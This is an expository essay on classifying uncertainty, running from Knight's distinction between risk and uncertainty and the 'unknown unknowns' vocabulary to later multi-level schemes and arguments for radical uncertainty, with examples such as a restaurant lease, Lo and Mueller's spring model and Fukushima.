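# Risk, Knightian uncertainty and unknown unknowns: whether the categories describe the world or the problem

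## Where the terms risk, uncertainty and unknown unknown come from

Economists, engineers and intelligence analysts often sort uncertainty by how much a person knows about what might happen. A common scheme has three categories: risk, where the person knows the possible outcomes and their odds; uncertainty, where nobody can supply the odds; and "unknown unknowns", the relevant things the person has not thought of. The economist Frank Knight gave risk and uncertainty their technical meanings in 1921, while trying to explain why businesses make profits. "Unknown unknown" spread in the 1960s among Americans who built weapons and had to explain what the weapons cost.

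One decision can involve risk, uncertainty and unknown unknowns. Suppose that in the autumn of 2019 a couple sign a ten-year lease on a restaurant. The building might burn down. They can't tell whether it will, but an insurer with records on thousands of commercial kitchens can price the possibility, so they buy insurance. The neighbourhood might also dislike the food. They have thought about this a great deal because their savings depend on it, but they can't look up how often this menu fails on this street. Then, in March 2020, the government orders dining rooms to close. They had not included this in their business plan, even as a possibility.

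The fire is a risk. The neighbourhood's taste is a case of Knightian uncertainty, meaning no measurable probability is available for the outcomes. For this couple, the closure was an unknown unknown.

### Knight's three kinds of probability

"Knightian" comes from the American economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) distinguished three ways of judging how likely something is.

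He called the first a priori probability. A perfect die favours none of its six faces, so anyone can work out without throwing it that the chance of a six is one in six. Knight thought it would be ridiculous to check this with a few hundred thousand throws, because no run of results would change the mind of someone who knew the die was perfect. He added that such cases almost never arise in business.

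Statistical probability comes from counting. Nobody can deduce how many buildings in a city will burn next year, but an insurer can tabulate past fires and use the proportion. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how the buildings are grouped. Because buildings differ from one another in ways that throws of a die do not, actuaries keep dividing them into smaller and more uniform groups. Knight found this paradoxical, because if the buildings and their circumstances were exactly alike, either all of them would burn or none would, leaving no probability to measure.

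Knight's example of what he called an estimate is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer does what calculations are possible and then judges how the venture will turn out. The chance that this judgment is wrong can't be calculated, and there are too few sufficiently similar factory extensions to tabulate. Knight wrote that for estimates there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". In the next chapter, he settled on "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable ones.

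Knight qualified this division more than its later reputation suggests. He wrote that statistical probability shades gradually into estimate, since no two buildings are exactly alike and probably no decision is wholly without precedent. Yet in his opening chapter he called measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty "categorically different" in their economic effects, and readers still dispute how the two statements fit together. He did not deny that the manufacturer puts a figure on the venture. In his account, people form an estimate, judge how good it is, and act on both. He objected that the resulting fraction looks like a probability but is not based on a set of cases.

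Knight also noticed a way around his own obstacle. One can group the decisions of a single person, rather than similar factory extensions, and ask how often that person has been right. He thought that firms do this informally all the time when they choose and pay people for their judgment. This is a large concession, because if a track record counts as a set of cases, some of what he called uncertainty looks measurable.

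### Why Knight wanted the distinction

Knight's subject was profit, by which he meant what remains after a business has paid for labour, land and capital. The economic theory of his day implied that perfect competition would eliminate profit, because rivals undercut one another until price equals cost, but in actual economies profit persists. One existing explanation was that profit rewards people for bearing risk. Knight argued that this cannot be right for measurable risk.

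Knight borrowed the example of bursting champagne bottles from the economist Hans von Mangoldt. Suppose a producer fills 100 bottles a year at a cost of 9.50 each, and almost exactly 5 burst every year. The total cost is 950, so each of the 95 remaining bottles has cost 10. Rivals can calculate this too, and competition pushes the price to 10. Buyers therefore pay for the broken bottles, and the producer earns nothing for having faced the breakages. A small producer whose losses vary from year to year can make them just as steady through insurance, which pools them with other producers' losses.

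According to Knight, chance therefore does not create profit as long as all the alternative possibilities are known and someone can ascertain the probability of each, even if individual events cannot be foreseen. Knight spent his chapter on cases where the probabilities are missing. People now use the term "unknown unknown" for cases where the list of possibilities is incomplete.

When the condition fails, an entrepreneur hires workers and rents premises at fixed rates but sells the product later at a price that nobody could have worked out in advance. The difference between revenue and costs is profit or loss. If the odds had been measurable, competitors would already have built them into wages, rents and prices. Knight concluded that "true" uncertainty, not risk, explains both profit and the difference between competition in theory and in practice.

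To show this, he first described an economy without uncertainty and then introduced uncertainty to see what changed. The first step had a more lasting influence than the conclusion. Bhide reports in *Uncertainty and Enterprise* that economists adopted his account of competition without uncertainty as a clear statement of price theory, but that George Stigler, a student of Knight's who later won a Nobel prize, thought the part on uncertainty lacked "substantive structure".

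Knight's purpose explains why he drew his line where pooling stops working. The line depends on whether cases can be grouped and has little to do with how ignorant anybody feels. A manufacturer may know far more about the factory than a householder knows about the wiring behind the walls, and still be the one facing uncertainty in Knight's sense.

### Keynes on the weight of evidence

*A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, treated a probability as a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. *Probability and arguments* (Peden, 2021) credits Keynes with being the first to set out this view systematically. Evidence has an amount as well as a direction, and Keynes called the amount its weight. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability but always adds weight. For example, many people would give heads one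 chance in two both for a coin that has come up heads in about half of ten thousand tosses and for a bent coin that nobody has tossed and whose bend might favour either side. The probability is the same, but the evidence about the first coin has much more weight. Keynes offered no general scale for weight, and he thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) describes a footnote in *The General Theory*, his 1936 book on employment, in which he explains that by "very uncertain" he does not mean "very improbable" and refers the reader to the *Treatise*'s chapter on weight.

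### Four terms and one urn

Four more terms recur in the literature, and one of Knight's examples illustrates all of them. An urn contains red and black balls, and someone is about to draw one. One man knows only that the urn contains both colours, while another knows that it contains three red balls for every black one.

The *state space* is the list of possible situations over which a person assigns probabilities. Here it has two entries, "red" and "black".

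A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability. The first man's credence in red is presumably 1/2 and the second man's is 3/4. Knight accepted that the first man, if forced to bet, would have to act as if the chances were equal. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, replying to Keynes in *Truth and Probability*, developed a theory of such degrees of belief, a "logic of partial belief".

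*Epistemic uncertainty* is uncertainty that people attribute to a lack of knowledge and that more data or better models could reduce. The first man's doubt about the proportion of colours is epistemic, since he could tip out the urn and count.

*Aleatory uncertainty* is uncertainty that people attribute to chance in the process itself. After the count, the second man knows the proportion exactly, but he still has aleatory uncertainty because he cannot say which ball will be drawn.

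Whether anything is ultimately aleatory is disputed, and Knight saw reasons for both answers. He conceded that with complete knowledge of the balls and the hand, there would seem to be no probability, only certainty. But he thought that successful reasoning about games of chance presupposes some real indeterminateness in the world.

Suppose that a third person has dropped a green ball into the urn. "Green" is missing from both men's state spaces. The second man's probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 add up to one, which leaves no probability for green, and counting a sample would help only if it happened to include the green ball. In these terms, an unknown unknown is an outcome missing from the state space. A known unknown is a question that someone has identified but cannot yet answer, such as the proportion of red balls for the first man.

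### From "unk-unks" to the Pentagon podium

Scattered uses of "unknown unknown" go back at least to the 1950s. The biochemist Melvin Calvin contrasted it with the "known unknown" in a commencement address in 1962. The phrase became jargon in American weapons procurement. In December 1968 the *Armed Forces Journal* published "The 'Known Unknowns' and the 'Unknown Unknowns'", an article about a distinction that Lieutenant General William Bunker had applied to technical problems in complex weapons. In August 1969 *Fortune* used the shorthand "unk-unks" in a headline about the aircraft maker Lockheed.

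Gilbert Fitzhugh, who chaired a presidential panel on defence, explained the term "unknown unknowns" to a Senate committee in December 1971. In testimony reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *You can't place a price on an unknown* (2021), he said that research engineers can use experience to plan for some unknowns, but that there always seem to be surprises from unknown unknowns. He complained that Congress and the Defense Department had put too much faith in cost estimates for projects that might take ten years. Knight had asked which hazards a business can turn into a fixed cost, and Fitzhugh was describing ones that nobody could budget for.

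The F-102 interceptor shows what such a surprise could cost. According to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the official history of the US defence secretary's office, the manufacturer Convair prepared for mass production while it was still developing the aircraft. Drag from the delta wing then kept the plane below the speed of sound. Convair had to discard 20,000 of its 30,000 tools, the next version proved too heavy, and a third retooling scrapped another $30 million worth. Even this is not a pure case of an unknown unknown, because every aircraft designer knows that wings produce drag, and Convair lacked the right figure for this wing.

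The same history gives reason to be suspicious when a contractor calls an overrun unforeseeable, since a firm that has bid too low has an interest in saying so. The history's chapter on innovation is called "Coping with 'Unanticipated Unknowns'", after a phrase that Hudson Drake of the aerospace company North American Rockwell used in a 1968 industry study. A division of that company was then building the Mark II, an electronic navigation and attack system for the F-111 aircraft. Between June 1966 and January 1968 the estimated cost of the Mark II rose from $425 million to $1.09 billion. William George, who reviewed the programme for the Pentagon in May 1968, found no major unexpected problems. He blamed a rushed schedule and unrealistic expectations about cost, and he suspected that the contractor had known what it was getting into.

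The public learned the vocabulary from Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, on 12 February 2002. According to the transcript in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports of no direct link. Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", and that the unknown unknowns tend to be the difficult ones. A reporter immediately asked whether this was an unknown unknown, but Rumsfeld would not say which it was. Another reporter later objected that nobody had asked about anything unknowable, only whether he knew of evidence. Rumsfeld answered that he could have said the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

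The reporters had the better argument about the definitions, because a question that someone has just asked cannot be an unknown unknown. Rumsfeld's remark about absent evidence concerns how to interpret a lack of evidence on a question already asked, which is a problem about known unknowns. His account of where he got the idea supports this reading. In his memoir *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld says he heard a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on missile threats. Its members worried that intelligence briefers who had no information about an activity were concluding that it had not happened.

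### The two-by-two table

The table below sorts information by whether a person has it and whether they realise that they have or lack it. Rumsfeld's three categories fill three of its four cells. The entries come from the restaurant example.

| | The person has the information | The person lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The person realises this** | *Known known*: the rent in the lease | *Known unknown*: whether the neighbourhood will like the food |
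| **The person does not realise this** | *Unknown known*: what one partner learned about slow Januaries in an earlier job and has not thought to apply | *Unknown unknown*: the order to close |

In 2004 the philosopher Slavoj Žižek filled the fourth cell with the "unknown known", by which he meant beliefs and practices that people disavow although they act on them. His example was the abuse of prisoners by American soldiers at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Early in Errol Morris's 2013 documentary *The Unknown Known*, Rumsfeld defined the term as things one thinks one knows but turns out not to. Later in the film he gave a definition that does fit the cell, which was things one knows without being aware of it.

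The earlier one describes a false belief, and the table has no place for false beliefs, which is a serious omission. At the same briefing Rumsfeld said that Iraq had an active programme of weapons of mass destruction. The table would class that claim as a known known, but the American inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no such programme.

The table also leaves out odds. A fire in the restaurant and a hostile neighbourhood are both known unknowns, but an insurer will price only the fire. Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty therefore divides the known unknowns into two groups, so the two schemes cannot simply be combined into a single scale.

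The table also describes what one observer knows, without saying who that observer is. Rumsfeld's memoir calls the attacks of 11 September 2001 perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown in American experience, but the people who planned them knew all about them. Similarly, epidemiologists had warned of pandemics for decades, so the order to close the restaurant may have been an unknown unknown only to people who had not read them. Or perhaps the problem was that the business plan covered only particular hazards. If the couple had asked what they would do if the restaurant had to close for three months for any reason, they could have prepared for the closure without ever thinking of a virus. Others would say that some events really are new, and that no reading or better planning could have put them on anyone's list. Calling something an unknown unknown could therefore describe the world, the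 speaker, or the problem as posed.

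## Scales of uncertainty and what they sort by

Knight used two categories and Rumsfeld three. Several later authors found this too coarse and drew up longer schemes, many of them running from complete certainty to complete ignorance. These schemes sort cases by different things. Two of them, from finance and policy analysis, sort by how much more data would help or by which part of a model is in doubt. Others sort by which part of a decision a person cannot specify, or by what that person has imagined. The same case can therefore be close to certainty on one scale and close to ignorance on another.

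### Sorting by how much data would help

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many people blamed quantitative models. Lo and Mueller (2010), in *WARNING*, replied that when such models fail, it is almost always because someone has applied methods suited to one level of uncertainty to a case at another. They distinguish five levels and use casinos to explain the middle ones. Both taught at MIT, and Lo was also chief investment strategist at an investment firm.

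At level 1, complete certainty, the starting conditions fix everything that follows. Level 2 is Knight's risk, and resembles an honest casino that posts its odds. At level 3 the casino is honest but does not post its odds, and a player has to infer them from past results. With enough results the player can get as close to level 2 as desired, so Lo and Mueller call this uncertainty fully reducible. At level 4 the casino may be dishonest and sometimes changes its rules without notice. This uncertainty is only partially reducible, because results from the old rules may not apply under the new ones, and some doubt would remain even with infinite data. Level 5 is ignorance that no data, computing power or hard thinking can reduce. Lo and Mueller jokingly add a level ∞, "Zen uncertainty", at which there is only suffering.

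Levels 2 and 3 correspond roughly to Knight's a priori and statistical probabilities. Levels 4 and 5 divide what he called uncertainty according to whether study can remove some of it or none.

### A block on a spring

To show the levels at work, Lo and Mueller take a block on a spring and make it harder and harder to predict. The block slides back and forth without friction, and its position at time t is

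x(t) = A cos(ωt + φ)

Here x is the block's distance from its resting point and A is the greatest distance it reaches. The angular frequency ω is how fast the block runs through its cycle, in radians per unit of time, and φ is where in the cycle it starts. Lo and Mueller set A = 2, ω = 1.5 and φ = 0.5. At t = 3.5 the angle is 1.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 = 5.75 radians, whose cosine is 0.8612, so the block is at 2 × 0.8612 = 1.7224. At level 1, anyone who has the three numbers can calculate the position exactly.

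For level 2 they add noise, shifting the block at each moment by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, and 1.96 × 0.15 is 0.294, so the block has a 5% chance of being outside the range from 1.4284 to 2.0164. Nobody can predict the block's exact position, but the odds are fully known.

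At level 3 the analyst no longer has the numbers and must estimate them. In Lo and Mueller's simulation the block completes one cycle an hour, and the analyst records its position every minute for a day, for a total of 1,440 readings. The noise is ten times as strong as the signal, but the analyst can still recover the frequency very well with a Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks a series into regular cycles and shows the strength of each.

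Level 4 has two oscillators, one with a cycle of 30 minutes and the other with a cycle of 60. A hidden random process switches the block from one to the other. The analyst knows none of this, and because position and speed carry over at every switch, there is no sudden jump to reveal it. How much the analyst can find out depends on how often the switches happen. When the half-life between switches is four hours, both frequencies show up in the Fourier transform. When it is 30 seconds, the block behaves much like a single oscillator with a frequency in between, and treating it as one works well. But when the half-life is 30 minutes, about as long as the cycles, the transform shows no clear pattern. When Lo and Mueller add noise as well, the two frequencies begin to emerge only from a dataset fifty times as large, or fifty days of readings.

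They then compare the noisy version with the Fourier transform of US economic growth from 1929 to 2008, and find the similarities striking. This is weak evidence that the economy works like the switching block, because the two graphs are alike in having no obvious pattern, and many other processes would produce that, including pure noise.

The example also fits its own level awkwardly. At level 4, some uncertainty is supposed to remain however much data is collected, yet here more data begins to reveal the two oscillators. An analyst who suspected switching could write down one larger model, containing both oscillators and the switching probability, and estimate it as at level 3. Lo and Mueller concede that this is always possible in principle, but say its usefulness depends on the larger model's complexity and purpose. They add, correctly, that even a well-estimated model may forecast badly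 if the analyst can't tell which oscillator is currently driving the block. But nobody can forecast the next spin at a casino with posted odds either, and they put the casino at level 2. The line between levels 3 and 4 seems to depend partly on which models the analyst has thought of and can estimate in practice.

### The loss of August 2007

Lo and Mueller's other example is a trading strategy. It buys stocks that have recently done worse than the market and sells short an equal value of stocks that have done better. (To sell short is to sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less.) The strategy makes money if the losers recover and the winners fall back.

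At level 2, where returns follow a known and unchanging distribution, a formula gives the expected profit. For level 3, Lo and Mueller use a simulation that Amir Khandani and Lo ran on US stock prices from January 1995 to August 2007. Before trading costs, the strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, which Lo and Mueller call too good to be true, and 0.13% a day in 2007. They put two of the remaining problems at level 4. One is that large trades push prices against the trader by an amount that depends on what competitors are doing that day. The other is that the long decline in profits might be chance, or might mean that too many funds had crowded into the same trade.

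Then, in August 2007, the simulated strategy lost about 25% in three days at leverage of 8:1. Judging how surprising this was requires knowing how US regulators count leverage. They add purchases and short sales together, so $100 million of each on capital of $100 million counts as 2:1, which is the basis for the daily returns above. The same positions on capital of $25 million count as 8:1. Moving from 2:1 to 8:1 therefore multiplies gains and losses by four, not eight.

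In 2006 the strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of 0.52%, or 2.08% when multiplied by four. Over three independent days the standard deviation grows by the square root of three, to 3.6%, so a loss of 25% is about seven standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a loss that large has a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹², which Lo and Mueller translate into once every 6.4 billion years, longer than the Earth has existed. Multiplying by eight instead of four would make the same loss about three and a half standard deviations, or roughly a once-in-46-years event in trading time.

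The estimate of 6.4 billion years has other problems. It counts every calendar day as a trading day, and with 250 trading days a year the wait rises to more than nine billion years. A much bigger problem is that it treats 2006, a calm year, as typical, which accounts for much of the wait of billions of years. In the same simulation, the daily standard deviation for 2000 was 1.68%, more than three times as high. By that measure, the August loss is only about two standard deviations, and even a normal distribution would produce one as bad in about one three-day period out of sixty. A trader in 2007 still had good reason to prefer the recent figure to an old one.

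Lo and Mueller reserve level 5, ignorance that hard thinking cannot cure, for the US Securities and Exchange Commission's temporary ban in 2008 on short sales of certain stocks, eventually 799 of them. They say that nobody could have modelled this quantitatively. The ban fits their definition badly, because it is easy to describe and a trader who had asked whether regulators might impose one could at least have formed a rough opinion. Lo and Mueller also assigned this level, like the others, after they knew which models had failed, which makes their general claim about failed models difficult to test.

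### Sorting by what is in doubt

Walker, Harremoës and colleagues wrote *Defining Uncertainty* (2003) for analysts who use models to advise governments. They thought most earlier schemes covered only one dimension of uncertainty or treated separate dimensions as one, so they asked three questions about each uncertainty.

The first concerns location, meaning the part of the analysis in doubt. It may be the context (where the analyst has drawn the boundaries of the problem), the model, the inputs, the parameters or the final result. The second concerns level, or how deep the doubt goes. Three levels lie between unattainable determinism and total ignorance. Under statistical uncertainty, probabilities describe the doubt adequately. Under scenario uncertainty, the analyst can say what might happen but cannot attach probabilities. Under recognised ignorance, the analyst knows that even the mechanisms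 are obscure. The third concerns nature, meaning whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatory, which the paper calls variability.

Analysts enter their answers in a matrix, with locations down the side and levels and natures across the top. A single input can occupy several boxes, and the entries hold only for a particular date. The matrix has no column for total ignorance, presumably because analysts could not identify what belonged there. Walker and colleagues also note that research can increase uncertainty by revealing unsuspected complications, whereas Lo and Mueller describe learning almost entirely as progress towards certainty.

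*Don't know, can't know* (Spiegelhalter and Riesch, 2011) lists five things that someone analysing a risk may be unsure about. Someone about to throw two dice known to be fair faces only event uncertainty, because the chance of two sixes is known to be 1 in 36 but the result of the throw is not. If the dice may be loaded, there is also parameter uncertainty. If the analyst cannot decide between two accounts of how dice behave, there is model uncertainty as well. The other two lie outside the model: inadequacies that the analyst acknowledges, such as having ignored the possibility of cheating, and inadequacies that the analyst does not know about.

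Spiegelhalter and Riesch call these levels, but all five can be present at once. They treat uncertainty as a relation with an object, a source and an "owner", the person who is uncertain. On this account the fifth level cannot be a property of the dice, because an analyst can move an omission from the fifth level to the fourth just by noticing it, without any change in the dice.

### Sorting by what a decision lacks

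Walker and colleagues deliberately left out doubt about how policymakers should value the results. In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) gives disagreements of this sort their own category. His matrix has four cells, depending on whether there are problems with the probabilities, the outcomes, both or neither. If neither is a problem, he calls the situation risk. If only the probabilities are, he calls it uncertainty, following Knight. If only the outcomes are, he calls it ambiguity, meaning that experts disagree about which options, benefits or harms to consider. If both are, he calls it ignorance.

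The word "ambiguity" can cause confusion here because decision theorists use it for known outcomes with unknown probabilities, the cell that Stirling labels "uncertainty".

His example is 63 studies that estimated the economic cost of the damage energy technologies do to health and the environment. Many reported a tiny margin of error or none. Together, the studies' results spanned many orders of magnitude, and the overlapping ranges could have supported almost any ranking of the technologies. This is good evidence that the individual studies were overconfident. It doesn't settle which cell the problem belongs in, because the researchers could have disagreed about the odds or counted different harms.

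Two philosophers, Bradley and Drechsler (2014), in *Types of Uncertainty*, divide decisions more finely. They start from a table devised by the statistician Leonard Savage, with a row for each available act, a column for each possible state of the world, and an entry for the consequence of each act in each state. Someone wondering whether to take an umbrella can be unsure about any part of this table:

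- Whether it will rain is *state uncertainty*.
- Whether the umbrella would keep its owner dry in the rain is *option uncertainty*, since it may have holes or the wind may turn it inside out.
- How bad it would be to get wet is *ethical uncertainty*, a term that covers any doubt about value, moral or not.
- Whether the table lacks a column that matters is *state-space uncertainty*.

Three dimensions underlie these types. The nature of an uncertainty depends on whether the person is judging what is possible, what is the case or what is desirable. Its object is either the actual world or what would happen if things were different. Its severity depends on how much information the person has. The levels of severity are certainty, mild uncertainty (enough information for a precise judgement), severe uncertainty (enough only for an imprecise one) and ignorance.

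Bradley and Drechsler's main thesis is that people can often convert one type of uncertainty into another, but that the resulting uncertainty is more severe. For example, a decision-maker can remove option uncertainty by describing the states in more detail. If "rain" is split into a state in which the umbrella would work and one in which it would leak, the result of taking the umbrella is certain in each. But the decision-maker now needs a probability for each state. A full description of a state would include what would follow from every act, even acts that nobody will perform, and the decision-maker may have no basis for assigning probabilities to such states. Bradley and Drechsler argue for the thesis case by case and do not offer a general proof. One could reply that the longer description adds no ignorance and only exposes what was already there. On either reading, the type of uncertainty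 assigned to the doubt about the umbrella depends on how the decision-maker describes the states.

### Sorting by what someone has imagined

The two-by-two table of knowns and unknowns had no place for false beliefs. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde, in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, fix this by counting a false belief as one kind of unknown. They sort the conceivable answers to each unknown into six cells, according to whether the answer is genuinely possible and whether the person considers it possible, has ruled it out, or has never imagined it.

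Their example is roulette. European wheels have a single zero, and American wheels have a double zero as well. Suppose two people are playing at an American table. One has never heard of the double zero. The other knows both kinds of wheel but wrongly believes that this one is European. A double zero will surprise both of them, but for different reasons, since the first has not imagined it and the second has ruled it out.

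Faulkner and colleagues use these cells to clarify the "Black Swan", the writer Nassim Taleb's name for an event that lies outside regular expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks predictable once people have explained it afterwards. They count an event as outside regular expectations if the person was in the position of either roulette player. A Black Swan therefore need not be something that nobody had thought of. The original black swans belong with the player who ruled out the double zero, because Europeans had used them as a figure of speech for something impossible since Roman times, until a Dutch expedition found some in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century.

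Learning can move an answer from unimagined to imagined, but it cannot make an answer genuinely possible, because that depends on the world. Faulkner and colleagues hold that many results are genuinely possible before a fair wheel spins, a position mostly absent from the other schemes. Someone who thinks physics has already settled the spin would say that only one result is genuinely possible. A practical difficulty is that people cannot list their own unimagined possibilities, since writing one down requires imagining it. The list has to come from an outsider, or from the same person later.

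The wording of a question also affects how much room it leaves for answers nobody has considered. Keynes's example, "Will there be a European war?", has two answers, and anyone can list them. "What will the position of wealthy people be in forty years?" leaves much more room. Even with the question about war, people may overlook something that affects which answer turns out to be right. Faulkner and colleagues connect such oversights with Keynes's weight of evidence, which on their reading is low when the evidence leaves out many relevant influences.

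### One reactor in six schemes

| Scheme | What it sorts | Number of classes | What moves a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Mueller | How far data and better methods can turn uncertainty into risk | 5 levels | More data, better theory or new technology |
| Walker and colleagues | Where in an analysis the doubt lies, how deep it is and where it comes from | 5 locations, 5 levels, 2 natures | New information or circumstances, in either direction |
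| Spiegelhalter and Riesch | What the analyst is unsure about | 5 levels | Settling a parameter or model, or noticing an omission |
| Stirling | Whether the probabilities, the outcomes or both are a problem | 4 cells | Evidence about the odds, or agreement on which outcomes count |
| Bradley and Drechsler | What kind of judgement a decision needs and how much information supports it | 3 natures, 2 objects, 4 severities | Redescribing the decision, or gaining information |
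| Faulkner and colleagues | What a person has imagined, against what is genuinely possible | 6 cells | Imagining an answer, or changing one's mind about it |

The same number means different things in different rows. Level 4 is partially reducible uncertainty for Lo and Mueller, but for Spiegelhalter and Riesch it is a weakness in the analysis that the analyst has admitted.

Suppose that in 2010 a regulator asks whether a particular reactor on the Japanese coast will melt down and release a large amount of radioactivity within a year. According to the STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, nuclear regulators had long used models that implied a given reactor would have such a release less than once in 1,000,000 years. After the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and at three reactors at Fukushima in 2011, the actual rate is worse than one in 4,000 reactor-years. The same tsunami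 caused all three Fukushima failures, so it may be fairer to count two accidents than four, which halves the rate to about one in 8,000. That is still more than a hundred times the rate the models implied. The comparison is imperfect because the record pools reactors of very different designs.

The schemes treat the modelled figure differently. In Lo and Mueller's terms, the problem is level 2 if the analyst trusts the figure. It is level 4 if the analyst notices that designs, crews and safety rules keep changing, so that a longer record never quite describes the reactors now running. With Spiegelhalter and Riesch's list, the analyst doesn't have to choose, and can report one in a million as the event uncertainty and then list separate doubts about the pumps' failure rate, the choice of model and whatever the model leaves out. Walker and colleagues would also split the case, putting the pumps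 under statistical uncertainty and the completeness of the model at some deeper level. They warn that statistical uncertainty deserves less attention when the model itself may be a poor description.

A sharper disagreement concerns whether anyone foresaw the accident. Bradley and Drechsler cite the Japanese tsunami and meltdown as a case of state-space uncertainty, because most people would have left these events out of their decision models. For Stirling, the regulator's question belongs under uncertainty rather than ignorance, because the outcome is well defined but its probability is doubtful. In Faulkner and colleagues' terms, the question has two answers, release or no release, and the regulator has imagined both.

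These placements conflict because Bradley and Drechsler list states of the world, which can include causes such as a great wave, while Stirling lists outcomes. A planner who had considered a meltdown but not the wave had overlooked a cause of an outcome already on the list. Even this may not describe the actual planners, since Bradley and Drechsler give no evidence about what particular planners had considered. If the planners had thought of a wave that high and dismissed it, as the second roulette player dismissed the double zero, they had imagined everything they needed to but misjudged the wave's probability.

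## The view that some uncertainty is different in kind

An analyst could move the Fukushima reactor from one category to another by describing the problem differently or by reading more. Some economists hold that this would not work for every question. They think nobody can state the odds for the price of copper in twenty years, however long the record, because the price depends on choices people have not yet made. Decision theorists have a separate argument for a difference in kind, which is that many people bet in ways that no assignment of probabilities can explain. The two arguments are independent, since someone could believe that the laws of physics already determine which ball will come out of an urn and still refuse to put a probability on its colour.

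### Futures that choices create

The best-known statement of the first argument comes from Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending the book he had published the year before. Keynes says that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, and neither is the chance that a Victory bond (a British government bond repaid by lottery) will be drawn. He calls life expectancy slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty include the prospect of a European war, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead. He writes that "we simply do not know" about these matters, and that there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability for them.

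Keynes thought that because people have to act anyway, they overlook their ignorance and behave as if they had listed the advantages and disadvantages of each course, multiplied each by its probability and added up the results. He accused classical economics of doing much the same. He allowed that the theory might work very well if people consumed goods soon after making them, but thought it needed more amendment the more people saved and invested for a distant date.

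The passage as a whole is less categorical than its famous sentence. Keynes calls life expectancy "slightly" uncertain and the weather "moderately" uncertain, which puts them on the same scale as the prospect of war. People in 1937 also knew something about the future price of copper. The price in 1957 was surely more likely to be between a tenth and ten times the 1937 price than a thousand times as high. Keynes could accept this, because he had argued in his *Treatise* that people can rank some probabilities without putting numbers on them. But he doesn't explain in the passage why there is no basis for numbers, and later economists tried to explain it.

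The British economist George Shackle traced this kind of uncertainty to choice itself. He thought a genuine choice starts something new, so its outcome cannot be settled beforehand, even as a set of odds. Important decisions also tend to destroy the conditions for repeating them. In Shackle's example, Napoleon could not fight Waterloo a hundred times to learn how often the Prussians would arrive too late.

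Shackle proposed replacing probability with "potential surprise", meaning how astonished a person would be if something happened. Probabilities must add up to one, so anyone who assigns some to a new possibility has to take it from the old ones. Potential surprise has no fixed total, so a general can find victory, stalemate and retreat all perfectly unsurprising, then think of a fourth outcome without changing his mind about the other three. But nobody can use potential surprise to calculate an average. Shackle instead had decision-makers compare the one gain and the one loss that most held their attention, which ignores much of what they believe about the outcomes in between.

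The American economist Paul Davidson (1991) put the argument in statistical language. In *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?*, he contrasted mainstream economists, who take probabilities either from past data or from personal belief, with the Post Keynesians, a school that builds on Keynes's ideas about money and uncertainty. His key term was "ergodic", which describes a process whose averages over one long history match its averages over all the histories it could have produced. For example, one die thrown many thousands of times comes up six about a sixth of the time, and so do many thousands of dice thrown once each. Anyone watching an ergodic process can therefore learn the odds from the past and apply them to the future.

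Davidson held that many economic processes are non-ergodic, because people's investments and inventions change the economy that generated the data. A longer record of the old economy would not reveal the odds in the new one. Galbraith, Palley and Vernengo (2024), in *Paul Davidson (1930-2024) and the Founding of Post Keynesian Economics*, report that he considered this fundamental uncertainty essential to understanding an economy that uses money.

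However, a non-ergodic process can still have well-defined probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to fill an urn with ten red balls or ten black ones, then draws from it forever, putting each ball back. Every possible sequence of draws is all red or all black, but the average over the possible sequences is half red, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet the chance of red is one half before the first draw, and after that draw everyone knows the colour of all the rest. *Third contribution to the ergodic/nonergodic critique* (2016) makes a similar but broader objection, using a simple ergodic model that lacks many of the properties Davidson's approach attributes to ergodic processes.

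Davidson's stronger point is that choices change the rules. That alone doesn't quite make the uncertainty different in kind, since a model can include changing rules if the modeller knows how they change, as with a block that switches between two springs. Davidson needs changes that nobody could have listed, or that nobody could have put odds on. He accepted that some processes may look ergodic for a while and that decision-makers have to work out whether theirs is one of them. But asking how far to trust the past record seems to be asking for a probability again. Davidson's defenders can reply that this judgement need not be a number.

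### Two recent versions

John Kay, an economist, and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, popularized the argument in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They call uncertainty "resolvable" if people can remove it by looking something up or can describe it with a known probability distribution. Otherwise they call it "radical". One of their examples is MESSENGER, a NASA probe that left Earth in 2004 and entered orbit around Mercury in 2011, as its engineers had calculated. They could do so because the laws of planetary motion are well understood and do not change, and because planets do not react to forecasts. Economic relationships change, and people react to economic forecasts.

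Kay and King also cite the meeting where President Obama's advisers estimated the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular compound in Pakistan. The estimates ranged from well below 50% to 95%, and Obama said the odds were fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he meant that he did not know, and they doubt the percentages helped him much. They recommend that decision-makers ask "What is going on here?", build the most coherent account they can, and look for plans that would work even if that account were wrong.

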